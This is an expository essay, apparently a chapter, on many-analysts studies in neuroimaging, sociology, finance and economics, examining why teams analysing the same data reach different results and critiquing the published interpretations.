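### The reversed maps

Seven teams submitted maps for hypotheses 1 and 3 that were roughly the reverse of the majority's, with high values where the others had low ones. Doing the task activates many parts of the brain regardless of the sums involved, and the areas that track value tend to show the opposite pattern. Four of the seven teams used models that did not properly separate the response to the size of the gain from this general response to the task, so their maps mostly showed the general response. Two others included extra variables that were correlated with the gain, which changed what their estimate meant. The organisers had no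 modelling details for the last team.

At least four of these models were errors rather than defensible alternatives, so some of the variation in NARPS came from mistakes, as it did with the use of club and league in the red-card study. The organisers' meta-analysis also included the reversed maps, which may be one reason it did not support hypotheses 1 and 3.

The reversed maps caused more trouble when Lefort-Besnard and colleagues reanalysed 55 of the NARPS maps. One of their methods gives less weight to maps that closely resemble each other, because near-duplicates add little information. In theory, this method is the optimal choice. But for hypothesis 1, it marked 48% of the voxels as significant, compared with 9% when every map had equal weight. Most of those voxels came from the reversed maps, which the method weighted more heavily because their errors made them unlike the others.

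One laboratory ran the 24 pipelines of Germani and colleagues, which produced similar maps. All the corrected methods marked about 30% of voxels on these pipelines. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but they assume that every pipeline suits the question and leave researchers to check this.

### Which choices went with a yes

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also looked for features of the pipelines that predicted positive answers, but the hypothesis being tested predicted them far better than any of these features. On a rough measure of how much each factor improved the prediction, the hypothesis scored 0.35, the smoothness of the map and the software package 0.04 each, and the method of correcting for multiple comparisons 0.02.

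Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes. The maps' estimated smoothness ranged from 2.5 to 21.3 mm, although teams had deliberately applied only 0 to 9 mm of smoothing, and the amount applied did not significantly predict their answers. The organisers concluded that the effect came from smoothness introduced by other steps, such as how teams modelled head movement. If so, agreeing on a smoothing setting would not remove this source of disagreement.

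When the organisers checked these results by repeatedly resampling the teams, only the effect of smoothness held up consistently, not the effects of software or of the method used to correct for multiple comparisons. In the original analysis, the odds of a yes were 6.69 times as high for teams that used the package FSL as for those that used SPM, which would turn a 20% chance into about 63%. The 21 FSL teams and 23 SPM teams had chosen their packages themselves, so other habits of FSL users could explain part of the gap. Teams that corrected for multiple comparisons with parametric methods, which assume a particular statistical distribution, also found more effects than teams whose methods avoid that assumption.

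Some of the variation probably came from details that no summary of the methods captures. All the teams wrote detailed reports, but only four published their code. *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines* (2026) describes the difficulties researchers met when they later tried to rebuild some of the pipelines. After the project ended, three teams changed a total of five answers from yes to no.

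### What researchers expected

The organisers opened their prediction markets about six weeks after the teams submitted their answers, while the results were still secret. One market had 83 active traders from the analysis teams, and the other had 65 researchers who had not taken part in the analysis. Each trader received tokens worth $50 and traded for ten days. A share in a hypothesis paid out in proportion to the fraction of teams that answered yes, so its price was the traders' joint forecast of that fraction.

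Both groups expected far too many positive answers. The average forecast was 60% among team members and 69% among outsiders, while the true average was 28%. Team members still ranked the hypotheses almost exactly right, with a correlation of 0.96 between forecasts and outcomes. They had an advantage because each knew their own team's answers, and most bet in line with those answers. The outsiders' correlation was 0.55, which could be due to chance with only nine hypotheses.

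The outsiders were especially inaccurate about the amygdala, where they expected about half of the teams to find an effect and only four did. A labelling mistake may have contributed, since the trading page described hypotheses 7 and 8 as being about negative rather than positive effects for the first four days, before the organisers corrected it and alerted the traders. However, hypothesis 9 was labelled correctly, and the outsiders overestimated it nearly as much.

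The organisers describe the overestimates as a marked optimism bias. But the traders were forecasting the share of teams that would report a significant result, which depends on the significance threshold as well as on brain activity. The pooled maps did support hypotheses 2, 4 and 6, for which team members forecast that 75% to 81% of teams would report a significant result, and 21% to 33% did. Traders may have correctly judged that those effects were in the data but overestimated how many analysis pipelines would find them significant.

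### Later studies of brain recordings

EEGManyPipelines repeated the exercise with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its 168 teams tested eight hypotheses on recordings from 33 people doing a memory task. Again, no two pipelines were identical. The project's final report to one of its funders, the Swedish foundation RJ, covers the hypotheses about event-related potentials, the brain's average electrical responses to an event. The report, *EEGManyPipelines*, gives an average consensus of 76.9% on these hypotheses.

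The report calls this a high consensus. If the figure is the average share of teams on the majority side, about 23% disagreed with the majority, slightly more than the 20% that the NARPS organisers took as proof that analytic choices have a major effect. The two projects differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves.

The size of the EEG effects and their significance depended on different analysis choices. Teams' choice of reference electrode and of the filter used to remove slow drifts in the signal predicted how large an effect they found. In the conference abstract *EEGManyPipelines*, Cesnaite and Busch link significance to the length of the baseline period, whether teams averaged over a time window, and how they corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, pipeline choices explained only a limited part of the variation in p-values for two of the three hypotheses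 the project examined this way.

Teams that performed the steps in an unusual order tended to find weaker effects. Unusual pipelines may be worse at detecting real effects, or common ones may exaggerate them. Real recordings cannot show which explanation is correct because the true effect is unknown, so RJ's report calls for tests on simulated data. Such tests would show which analysts are right but would not make them agree. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge with simulated scans from positron emission tomography (PET), another imaging method, in which teams reached different results even though they had fewer choices than in a real study.

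Agreement was similar for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) had 38 teams analyse two datasets. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on results for groups of participants, and agreement was highest on hypotheses with strong support in earlier research, such as that speech activates the brain's hearing area. The teams agreed less on results for individuals, though better data improved agreement. Teams that were more confident in their analysis also agreed more with one another, and more experienced teams tended to be more confident. In the red-card study, by contrast, results varied about as much among the more expert teams as among the rest. Experience with a particular instrument may matter more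 than general statistical training, but part of the agreement could also come from experienced teams knowing which answer earlier research supports.

All of these methods measure the brain from outside the skull. Neuroscientists who put electrodes into the brain have often assumed that their data are less ambiguous. At a hackathon in Lisbon in March 2026, 18 teams analysed recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice. One question was which area, if any, had the most sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity that neuroscientists associate with memory. The organisers report in The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers* that 12 of the 17 teams that answered found no difference between the areas.

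Some of the 12 in this apparent majority had detected almost no ripples anywhere, while others had detected up to ten a minute in every area. Like Teams B and C, they gave the same answer for incompatible reasons. Some teams counted any burst that passed a threshold in the filtered signal. Others also required a simultaneous sharp wave, and some relied partly on judging the traces by eye. The multiple-choice answers hid this disagreement between the measurements, whereas the yes-or-no answers in NARPS hid agreement between the maps. The organisers of both studies could discover this only because they had collected more than the answers.

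The hackathon is weaker evidence than NARPS. About 40 people took part, and the organisers have so far described it in a magazine article, without a full account of the methods. They also deliberately left the questions vague, to mirror everyday research. The teams split almost evenly among the available options on two questions about how brain areas or cells influence one another or fire together, as had teams at a similar event in 2025. They agreed much more on a question about decoding, meaning how accurately an algorithm can classify something from the recorded activity. The organisers say this is because classification accuracy is a single well-defined number that most approaches arrive at.

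## Immigration and support for social policy, analysed by 73 teams

The NARPS organisers had little success predicting the teams' answers from a handful of pipeline features. Social scientists Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) later made a much more thorough attempt in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They then recorded the decisions behind each model the teams had designed and tried to predict the results from those decisions.

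The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had earlier used this hypothesis to explain why social security differs between North America and Europe. Later studies have variously found that immigration lowers support for social programmes, raises it or makes no difference.

### The data and the task

The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs for everyone who wants one, health care, a decent standard of living for the old, the same for the unemployed, smaller income differences, and housing for those who can't afford it. The organisers supplied up to five waves of the survey, from 1985 to 2016, for 31 mostly rich countries. They added two measures of immigration: the immigrant share of each country's population (the stock) and the net change in it (the flow).

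The teams had 161 members, of whom 46% had a background in sociology and 25% in political science. Most had taught data analysis. All would be co-authors regardless of their results. Their first task was to reproduce a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. Each team then designed what it considered the best test of the hypothesis and submitted a plan before running the test.

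The organisers checked every team's code, and some teams corrected their results after the organisers failed to reproduce them. Coding mistakes should therefore matter less here than in NARPS.

Most teams submitted at least 12 models, because they tested each of the six survey questions against both measures of immigration. One team submitted 124. Another did some preliminary tests, decided that the data could not test the hypothesis, and stopped. In total, 71 teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. The study is hard to compare with others because most teams submitted several estimates instead of one. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a 2024 paper that reviewed many-analysts studies in the social sciences, left it out because it was unclear which estimate to use for each team.

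### Estimates and conclusions

When each team is weighted equally, about 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. About 17% were positive and significant, and the other 58% were not significantly different from zero.

The teams also stated their conclusions in words. Sixteen of them drew separate conclusions for the stock and the flow of immigrants, which brought the total to 89:

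| Conclusion about the hypothesis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 54 | 60.7% |
| Supported | 23 | 25.8% |
| Not testable with these data | 12 | 13.5% |

The published paper gives the share of supporters as 28.5%, apparently because someone swapped two digits, and the organisers repeated the figure in their replies to critics.

Some of this disagreement may come from how teams used the labels. The organisers let each team decide what counted as support, rejection or untestability. "Rejected" generally meant that a team had found no clear effect, which is weaker than evidence against one. Two teams with the same inconclusive estimates could therefore have chosen different labels, one "rejected" and the other "not testable".

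### Reading the unexplained 95%

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions in the teams' models, including the choice of countries, survey waves, control variables and type of regression. They also counted each team's software, expertise and prior beliefs as decisions. They set aside 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made and used the other 107 to predict the estimates. To avoid fitting noise, they added the decisions in groups and kept only those that clearly improved the prediction.

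Research design decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. In total, 95.2% remained unexplained. The organisers concluded that they had found "a hidden universe of idiosyncratic researcher variability".

Most of the variance was among results from the same team, so the 95% figure does not mean that 95% of the disagreement between teams is unexplained. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the social scientist Per Engzell (2023) objected that the headline finding mixed differences between teams with differences among one team's own results, which researchers report routinely. He pointed out that Brady and Finnigan's original paper had 174 estimates, which were also a mixture of negative, positive and null results.

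*Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) reported that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance. The original paper had left 82.4% of this between-team variance unexplained, which is about 9% of the total (0.824 × 11.2%). Unexplained differences among estimates from the same team made up another 86% of the total.

Breznau and Rinke consider 11.2% a nontrivial share, and they note that the teams still reached conflicting conclusions, which are what readers of a published study usually remember. These points reasonably support the claim that analysts matter, but they don't justify using the 95.2% figure to measure how much.

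### How decisions can cause results without predicting them

A team's decisions together completely determine the estimate it gets from a given dataset. A model can still fail to predict the results from those decisions. The simplest reason is that the effect of one decision can depend on another.

Suppose teams make only two choices, how to measure immigration and which countries to include, and get these invented estimates:

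| | All countries | Western Europe only |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of immigrants | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Flow of immigrants | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The average estimate is zero whether teams used the stock or the flow of immigrants, and for either choice of countries. A model that adds the separate effects of these two choices will therefore predict zero for every team and explain none of the variance, even though the two choices together determine every estimate.

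Here, adding a term for the combination of choices, called an interaction, would be enough to predict all four results. But 107 decisions form more than 5,500 possible pairs, and about half of those pairs occurred in too few models, or varied too little, to be useful. Larger combinations were even rarer. No two of the teams' models were identical, so there was never a second model with the same complete set of decisions to learn from.

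The number of teams limits the search even more than the number of models does. Breznau and colleagues had 87 cases at the team level, and they cite advice that such a model needs at least ten cases per variable, and ideally closer to 50. By the lower standard, they could include about eight variables. They went well beyond that when a reviewer asked them to search for interactions. They drew random sets of seven pairs of decisions, fitted over a million models and kept the best, but none explained more than their main model. This search covered only interactions between two decisions. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, cite a later simulation by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues in which no single choice explained much of the variation but higher-order interactions explained a good deal of it.

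In the original paper, Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 possible models by computer for comparison, and found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. They stress that the real teams' decisions explained far less. But the researchers set every decision in the simulation themselves, so none could be hidden, and their method still left 84% of the variance unexplained. Most of the 95.2% unexplained in the real teams' results could therefore reflect the limits of the method.

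Real teams also make choices that nobody records, and some of the 59 rare decisions may have been important. The study cannot separate the effects of these choices from interactions among the recorded ones. Its result is good evidence that no short list of decisions, each with a fixed effect, explains the spread, but much weaker evidence that the causes are unknowable.

### Small effects and conflicting verdicts

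A share of variance also doesn't measure how large the variance is. Mathur and colleagues found that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, meaning that a one-unit rise in immigration went with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation in either direction. By convention, even a "small" effect is about five times that size. They questioned whether this was "massive variation", as Breznau and colleagues had called it.

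They also suggested that much of the spread might be ordinary sampling error, which the teams' confidence intervals already include. Removing their estimate of that error shrank the range to ±0.014. This step is less convincing than the first. If the method ignored the sampling error that analyses of the same data share, it subtracted too much. Sampling error could still explain some of the differences, because the teams used different countries, survey waves and questions.

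People within a country disagree a great deal about the role of government, so no national characteristic could explain more than a modest part of the differences between individuals. An effect that is small relative to those differences could be more noticeable in a country's average opinion. But the effects would have to be much larger than ±0.037 to show that teams found strong effects in opposite directions.

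Mathur and colleagues attribute the mixture of significant results to the size of the survey, since with tens of thousands of respondents even a trivial estimate can be statistically significant. But immigration varies only by country and year, so 31 countries and five waves provide at most 155 values of each measure, however many people answered the survey. Teams allowed for this in different ways. A team that treated all respondents as independent would get a standard error much too small, as could happen with the pupils in the tutoring example.

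The organisers largely accepted the criticism. In *Reply to Mathur et al.*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, and that the teams had also relied on statistical significance. The share of a team's results that were significant explained 25% of the variation in conclusions, far more than anything else the organisers measured. Roughly a quarter of the conclusions supported the hypothesis, although the effects were consistently small. As in NARPS, the teams' conclusions differed much more than their results.

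### One hypothesis or several?

Engzell also argued that the teams had in effect tested several hypotheses. They could choose among six policy areas and at least two measures of immigration. Some compared countries, while others followed changes within each country over time. Immigration could plausibly affect support for housing but not for pensions, or have an effect when it rises quickly but not when it is merely high. Engzell therefore thought it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied.

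Auspurg and Brüderl had made much the same complaint about the red-card study. Breznau and Rinke replied that the variation remained after they accounted for which measures each model used. This answers part of the objection, but it does not rule out that the measures matter only in combination with other choices. Breznau and Rinke agreed that a more precise question might reduce disagreement, but said that nobody yet had the evidence to know by how much.

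Engzell's other two points concern what the study found about immigration. First, most estimates were close to zero, as in the paper the teams had started from, so one could reasonably call the project a successful replication of a null result. Second, surveys of this kind are poorly suited to a causal question, since countries with more immigrants differ from others in many ways. Breznau and colleagues themselves wrote that the project had neither strengthened nor weakened the evidence for the hypothesis.

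### Did the teams' politics affect their results?

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers about their views. In the 2022 paper, a team's results were not significantly associated with its attitudes to immigration, prior belief in the hypothesis, or expertise. Prior beliefs had also played a weak role in the red-card study. Four years later, Breznau and the economist George Borjas reached a different conclusion from the same data.

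Borjas and Breznau classified teams by their members' answers to a question on whether immigration laws in their own country should be relaxed or made tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half of the 158 researchers chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members chose 5 or 6. Because so few researchers favoured tougher laws, they generally counted a team as anti-immigration if even one member chose 1 or 2.

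The raw figures come from Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). "Large" estimates here are those in the lowest or highest tenth of all 1,253:

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
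| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average rating by peers (standardised) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but the 11.9% is only 16 models. With controls for the researchers' disciplines, skills, experience and team size, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.085 (standard error 0.031, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15).

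Borjas and Breznau interpret each estimate as the change in the share of people who support social programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. On this reading, the gap is 8.5 percentage points of support. But some estimates are hard to believe on that scale. A tenth are below −0.071, which would mean that a rise in the immigrant share from 10% to 20% could cut support from about 80%, its level in the 2006 survey, to about 9%.

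They attribute the conflict with the 2022 paper to its regression, which tested the effect of ideology while holding research design constant. If researchers' politics affect their results by influencing how they design the analysis, comparing only teams with similar designs hides the effect. This criticism of the regression is sound, but the 2022 paper also compared teams' average results with their attitudes without holding design constant, and again found no significant association.

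The new result depends heavily on controlling for discipline. Without any controls, the gap was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which is not significant. Controlling for discipline alone doubled the gap to 0.10. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines teach different methods and may differ in their politics, so a fair comparison has to account for discipline.

To find out how ideology might affect the estimates, Borjas and Breznau looked at five design choices: whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants, whether to model variation between country-years, whether to include all countries, and whether to use the 2016 wave. These choices produced 58 combinations. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Borjas and Breznau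 calculated that differences in these choices accounted for 68% of the gap, or 54% with another measure of ideology.

Those percentages are probably too high. The expected result for each combination is the average of the estimates from teams that used it. When only anti-immigration teams used a combination, that average includes the effect of everything else they did, but the calculation attributes the whole average to the five choices.

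### The dispute over the ideology result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who had also reanalysed the red-card data, reproduced the published numbers in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* but attributed the association to a coding error. The regression compared teams within categories based on their members' disciplines, so a team that was alone in its category had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. This effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include these teams, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had.

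The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes further results from their comment. Ideology had no significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they estimated. The exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had run a similar check with 883 models and found an effect in 88.2% of them, though they counted any p-value below 0.10. The two pairs of researchers got nearly opposite results from the same dataset because they disagreed about which analyses were defensible.

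In their response, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and saw no need to correct their conclusions. They said they had already acknowledged the small sample and other limitations. A preprint of the response, by Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none robust, which might suggest bias. It might equally mean that they choose studies they already suspect. Either way, their record is irrelevant to whether four teams dropped out of this comparison.

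Calling the discipline categories an error is partly a matter of taste. It matters more that the treatment of four of the 71 teams can decide whether the effect is significant, and that one side of the comparison has only nine teams. Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory and say that nine teams are too few for a reliable estimate. They also could not randomly assign political views to researchers, but experimenters can assign different personas to AI analysts, and these do shift the analysts' conclusions.

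It is unclear which result a biased researcher would have wanted. Researchers' views on immigration had almost no correlation (−0.08) with belief in the hypothesis. As a reader commented under the blog post, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite.

Even if the association is real, it is compatible with the original finding that researchers' characteristics explained little. Borjas and Breznau's main regression, which includes ideology and all the controls, explains about 7% of the variation in the estimates. Ideology could shift the average result of a group of teams and still predict any one team's result poorly.

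## Where economists' estimates diverge

Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the spread after the fact by relating the teams' results to their decisions. Two groups of economists instead changed the conditions their teams worked under. One gave finance researchers several rounds of feedback and checked whether their estimates converged. The other had researchers answer the same question three times, with fewer choices each time.

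### The nonstandard error

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024) describes the finance project, in which 164 teams of one or two people analysed the same trading data. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied 720 million records of trades from 2002 to 2018 in EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts that track an index of large euro-area companies. Another 34 researchers, mostly senior, rated the teams' papers and commented on them. Everyone who finished became a co-author, whatever they found. *Non-Standard Errors* (Bosch-Rosa and Kassner, 2023), a discussion-paper version with two of the many co-authors on its cover, gives the detailed results. Researchers have since repeated the project with AI agents.

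Each team chose its own measures to estimate the average yearly percentage change in six features of the market. Some features needed a lot of interpretation. Market efficiency, for example, meant how closely prices follow a random walk, in which past price changes don't help to predict the next one. Finding the clients' share of trading took little more than arithmetic, because the file shows whether each side of a trade was acting for a client or for itself.

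Menkveld and colleagues call the spread of the teams' estimates the nonstandard error (NSE). They measure it by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

NSE = Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅

The word "error" does not imply that anyone made a mistake. The organisers chose the interquartile range as their measure because it ignores extreme values, and there were many. One team estimated that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, which helped raise the standard deviation of the estimates to 5,817.5%. The interquartile range was 6.7%.

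A standard error is a standard deviation, so it needs converting before it can be compared with an interquartile range. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so the median standard error for market efficiency, 2.5%, corresponds to an interquartile range of 3.4%. The table applies the same conversion to all six trends. The realised spread is the gross profit of traders who post prices for others to accept. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best price available.

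| Yearly change in (%) | Median estimate | Nonstandard error | Range implied by the median standard error | Nonstandard error after all feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Realised spread | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Realised spread paid by clients | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Market orders as a share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
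| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 |

The original 2021 version of *Nonstandard Errors* described nonstandard errors as "on par with standard errors". That is fair as an average, but the ratio of nonstandard to standard errors ranges from about 0.6 for the two simple shares to 2 for market efficiency.

The teams disagreed less about the trend in the clients' share than about how certain it was. The middle half of their estimates lay between −3.5% and −2.4% a year. But the middle half of their standard errors ranged from 0.3% to 2.0%, so some teams found very strong evidence of a decline while others found no statistically significant evidence of one.

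### Adding the two kinds of uncertainty

Bosch-Rosa and Kassner write the estimate of team j as the sum of two parts:

Xⱼ = eⱼ + εⱼ

Here eⱼ is the answer the team's method would give with unlimited data, and εⱼ is the sampling error. For a team and a sample both picked at random, the variances add up:

total variance = between-team variance + sampling variance

This sum assumes that each method's sampling error averages to zero, so that the two parts are uncorrelated. It also treats the teams as a random draw from the analysts who might have done the work. It describes only the scatter around the average method, so if most teams share a bias, neither term includes it.

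The observed spread across teams is not quite the between-team variance, however. All the teams used one sample, so their sampling errors were partly the same. If any two teams' errors have a correlation of ρ and all have equal variance, then

observed variance across teams = between-team variance + (1 − ρ) × sampling variance

When ρ is 1, sampling error moves every estimate equally and adds nothing to the observed spread. When ρ is 0, the observed spread already includes all of the sampling error, so adding the squared standard error would count it twice.

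For market efficiency, a nonstandard error of 6.7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.0%, and the median standard error was 2.5%. The total uncertainty is √(5.0² + 2.5²), or 5.6%, if ρ is 1, and 5.0% if ρ is 0. Both are about twice the standard error a typical team reported. The organisers reran many of the teams' methods on resampled data and found an average correlation between test results of only 0.03 for this question. If that is a fair guide to ρ, about a quarter of the observed variance was ordinary sampling error that differed from method to method.

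### The choices behind the finance estimates

After the project, the teams filled in a questionnaire about their main choices, and the organisers used the answers to rebuild simplified versions of the analyses. Most of the trends depended heavily on how often a team sampled the data and which model it used to estimate the trend.

Percentage changes and daily data interact badly. Suppose a measure alternates each day between 1 and 2. Its rises are 100% and its falls are 50%, so the average daily change is +25%, although there is no trend. Over 250 trading days, that adds up to 6,250% a year. Logarithms avoid the problem because the rises and falls cancel out. But 60% of the teams used percentage changes, and 37% worked with daily data. When the organisers compared sampling frequencies for the percentage-change model, the median trend was −4.56% a year with yearly data, −200% with monthly data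 and −23,000% with daily data, the last of which a careful reviewer would probably catch.

Other choices were easier to defend. To judge how closely prices followed a random walk, some teams compared price changes over seconds with changes over minutes, and nearly all of these analyses showed a decline in efficiency. Others compared changes over days with changes over months, and about half of these analyses showed an increase. Prices can become less predictable over months while becoming more predictable over seconds, so the teams arguably had different estimands, as Auspurg and Brüderl said of the red-card teams.

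The organisers doubt that vague questions explain the spread, because even the clients' share of volume had a nonstandard error of 1.2%. But that is less than a fifth of the nonstandard error for market efficiency, and the organisers acknowledge that more precise questions tended to produce less disagreement. Their data seem to support the critics on this point at least as much as they support the organisers.

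### Whether better work agreed more

The organisers measured quality in three ways. They combined seniority, publications, experience and team size into a score for each team. An independent agency, Cascad, checked whether each team's code reproduced its results. The 34 evaluators rated the papers.

A team's overall score for credentials made almost no difference to the nonstandard error, though higher-scoring teams produced fewer extreme estimates. Teams with a senior academic agreed more with one another, but teams with a publication in a leading journal agreed less. The quality of the work mattered more than credentials. A one-standard-deviation increase in reproducibility went with a 25% smaller nonstandard error, and the same increase in the evaluators' rating went with a 33% smaller one.

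The rating result is partly circular if evaluators marked papers down for implausible estimates, and it also depends on the method of analysis. The 2021 version, which followed the preregistered plan, reported that the spread was only weakly related to any of the three measures of quality. After comments from reviewers at the *Journal of Finance* and others, the organisers switched to a method that is less sensitive to outliers. The new method suits the data better, but they chose it after seeing the data. The conclusion about evaluators' ratings is therefore less secure than the one about reproducibility, where the size of the effect barely changed. A 10% improvement in reproducibility went with a 1.2% narrower spread in the original version and a 1.1% narrower one in the revision.

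Few participants foresaw how much they would disagree. The organisers asked every team to predict the standard deviation of the estimates, and paid some of them $300 if their guess was within 50% of the actual figure. On average, the predictions were 71.7% too low. A few absurd estimates had inflated the actual standard deviations, and the organisers later regretted not asking about the interquartile range instead. Even after they removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, at least three-quarters of teams had guessed too low on five of the six trends. The exception was the clients' share of volume, which is simple to calculate and where the average prediction was only 9% too low. Researchers seem to know roughly how much they will disagree about simple calculations but to underestimate their disagreement about harder ones.

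### One policy question, asked three times

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) and a large group of co-authors examined more directly which choices matter. They reasoned that if removing a choice makes the estimates converge, that choice must have been making them differ. Their Many-Economists Project offered $2,000 and co-authorship to researchers who completed every stage. Of 295 eligible researchers, 146 did so, and the results cover 145 of them.

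The question concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an American programme that began in 2012. It allowed some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children to work for two years at a time without fear of deportation. The researchers had to estimate how eligibility affected the chance that a Mexican-born person of Mexican ethnicity worked full-time (at least 35 hours a week) in 2013–2016. All of them used the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey.

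In the free round, the researchers chose their own design and prepared the data as they liked. In the set-design round, the organisers told them to compare a treated group, eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012, with a comparison group, people aged 31 to 35 who would have been eligible if they had been younger. The effect was the change in full-time work in the treated group relative to the change in the comparison group. In the clean-data round, the design stayed the same, but the organisers supplied a finished file with both groups already marked.

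| | Free round | Set-design round | Clean-data round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range, weighted | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Statistically significant estimates | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

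The weighted figures, which Huntington-Klein and Portner use as their main results, give more influence to estimates with small standard errors. The weighted and unweighted figures show the same pattern. Requiring the same research design made the researchers' samples far more alike, but their estimates moved slightly further apart. The estimates converged only when everyone had the same clean data.

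### Why a set design did not bring agreement

The organisers compared everyone's code with the instructions and found that many researchers had not followed the design exactly. On each of six criteria for the treated group (ethnicity, birthplace, citizenship, age on arrival, age in 2012, and education or military service), between 74% and 81% of researchers used the expected definition. If errors on different criteria were independent, only about 23% would have used the expected definition on all six.

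The actual share is unclear because Huntington-Klein and Portner give 20–25% in their text, but the counts in their table come to 47 of 145, or 32%. Either way, most researchers departed from the protocol somewhere. Many of the departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at 16 when the rule said before 16. Some were mistakes. Four researchers, for example, included non-veterans where the rule required veterans, probably because they misread the survey's numerical codes.

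These departures split the estimates into two clusters. Researchers who matched the treated group exactly tended to get larger effects, close to those most researchers would later find in the clean-data round. The others mostly stayed near the estimates from the free round. Huntington-Klein and Portner had not planned this comparison, and they say it does not explain everything, but it accounts for the otherwise odd widening in the spread of estimates, since the instructions changed only some researchers' answers.

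The two rounds also differed in ways unrelated to how researchers followed instructions. The organisers had accidentally left the education requirement out of the free round. The set design also used far fewer people, which doubled the median standard error. Unless all the researchers kept the same people in their samples, some of that extra sampling error would appear as disagreement between their estimates.

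The step from the set design to the clean data is a better test because the design stayed fixed. Researchers who followed the instructions should have arrived at about the same sample as the finished file, which had 17,382 people. But in the set-design round, the median sample was 25,414, and a quarter of researchers had more than 48,000. A small part of the excess was legitimate, because the finished file left out 2012 and the earlier instructions did not. The rest came from how researchers turned the same written definition into code.

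Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation in applied economics. The evidence favors this conclusion but is limited. None of their planned tests found a statistically significant fall in the variance of the estimates, and the standard deviation was about 10 percentage points in every round. The estimates moved closer together only in the middle of the distribution, and a few very large ones remained even with clean data. No group repeated the free round three times, so practice could have contributed. Analysts who all use one finished file also share any errors in it. Huntington-Klein and Portner warn that standards not based on evidence could lead analysts to agree on a wrong answer.

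Other choices seem to have mattered less, even though they varied widely. The researchers used 333 different sets of control variables across 435 submissions. Stable habits of particular researchers did not explain the spread either. A researcher's estimate in one round barely predicted their estimate in the next (the correlations were 0.20 and 0.08), and their background and experience did not predict their results.

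In the clean-data round, researchers still differed on whether their estimates were statistically significant. Their choices of estimation method, survey weights and type of standard error explained 2% of the variation in the estimates, but 34% of the variation in whether they were significant.

### Choices that a reader never sees

Economists argue openly about research design and control variables, and they expect a paper to describe both. They rarely describe data cleaning in the same detail. Huntington-Klein, Arenas and colleagues (2021) showed in *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics* that this can conceal influential decisions. They had seven researchers independently redo each of two published analyses from the raw data, without telling them which papers the questions came from.

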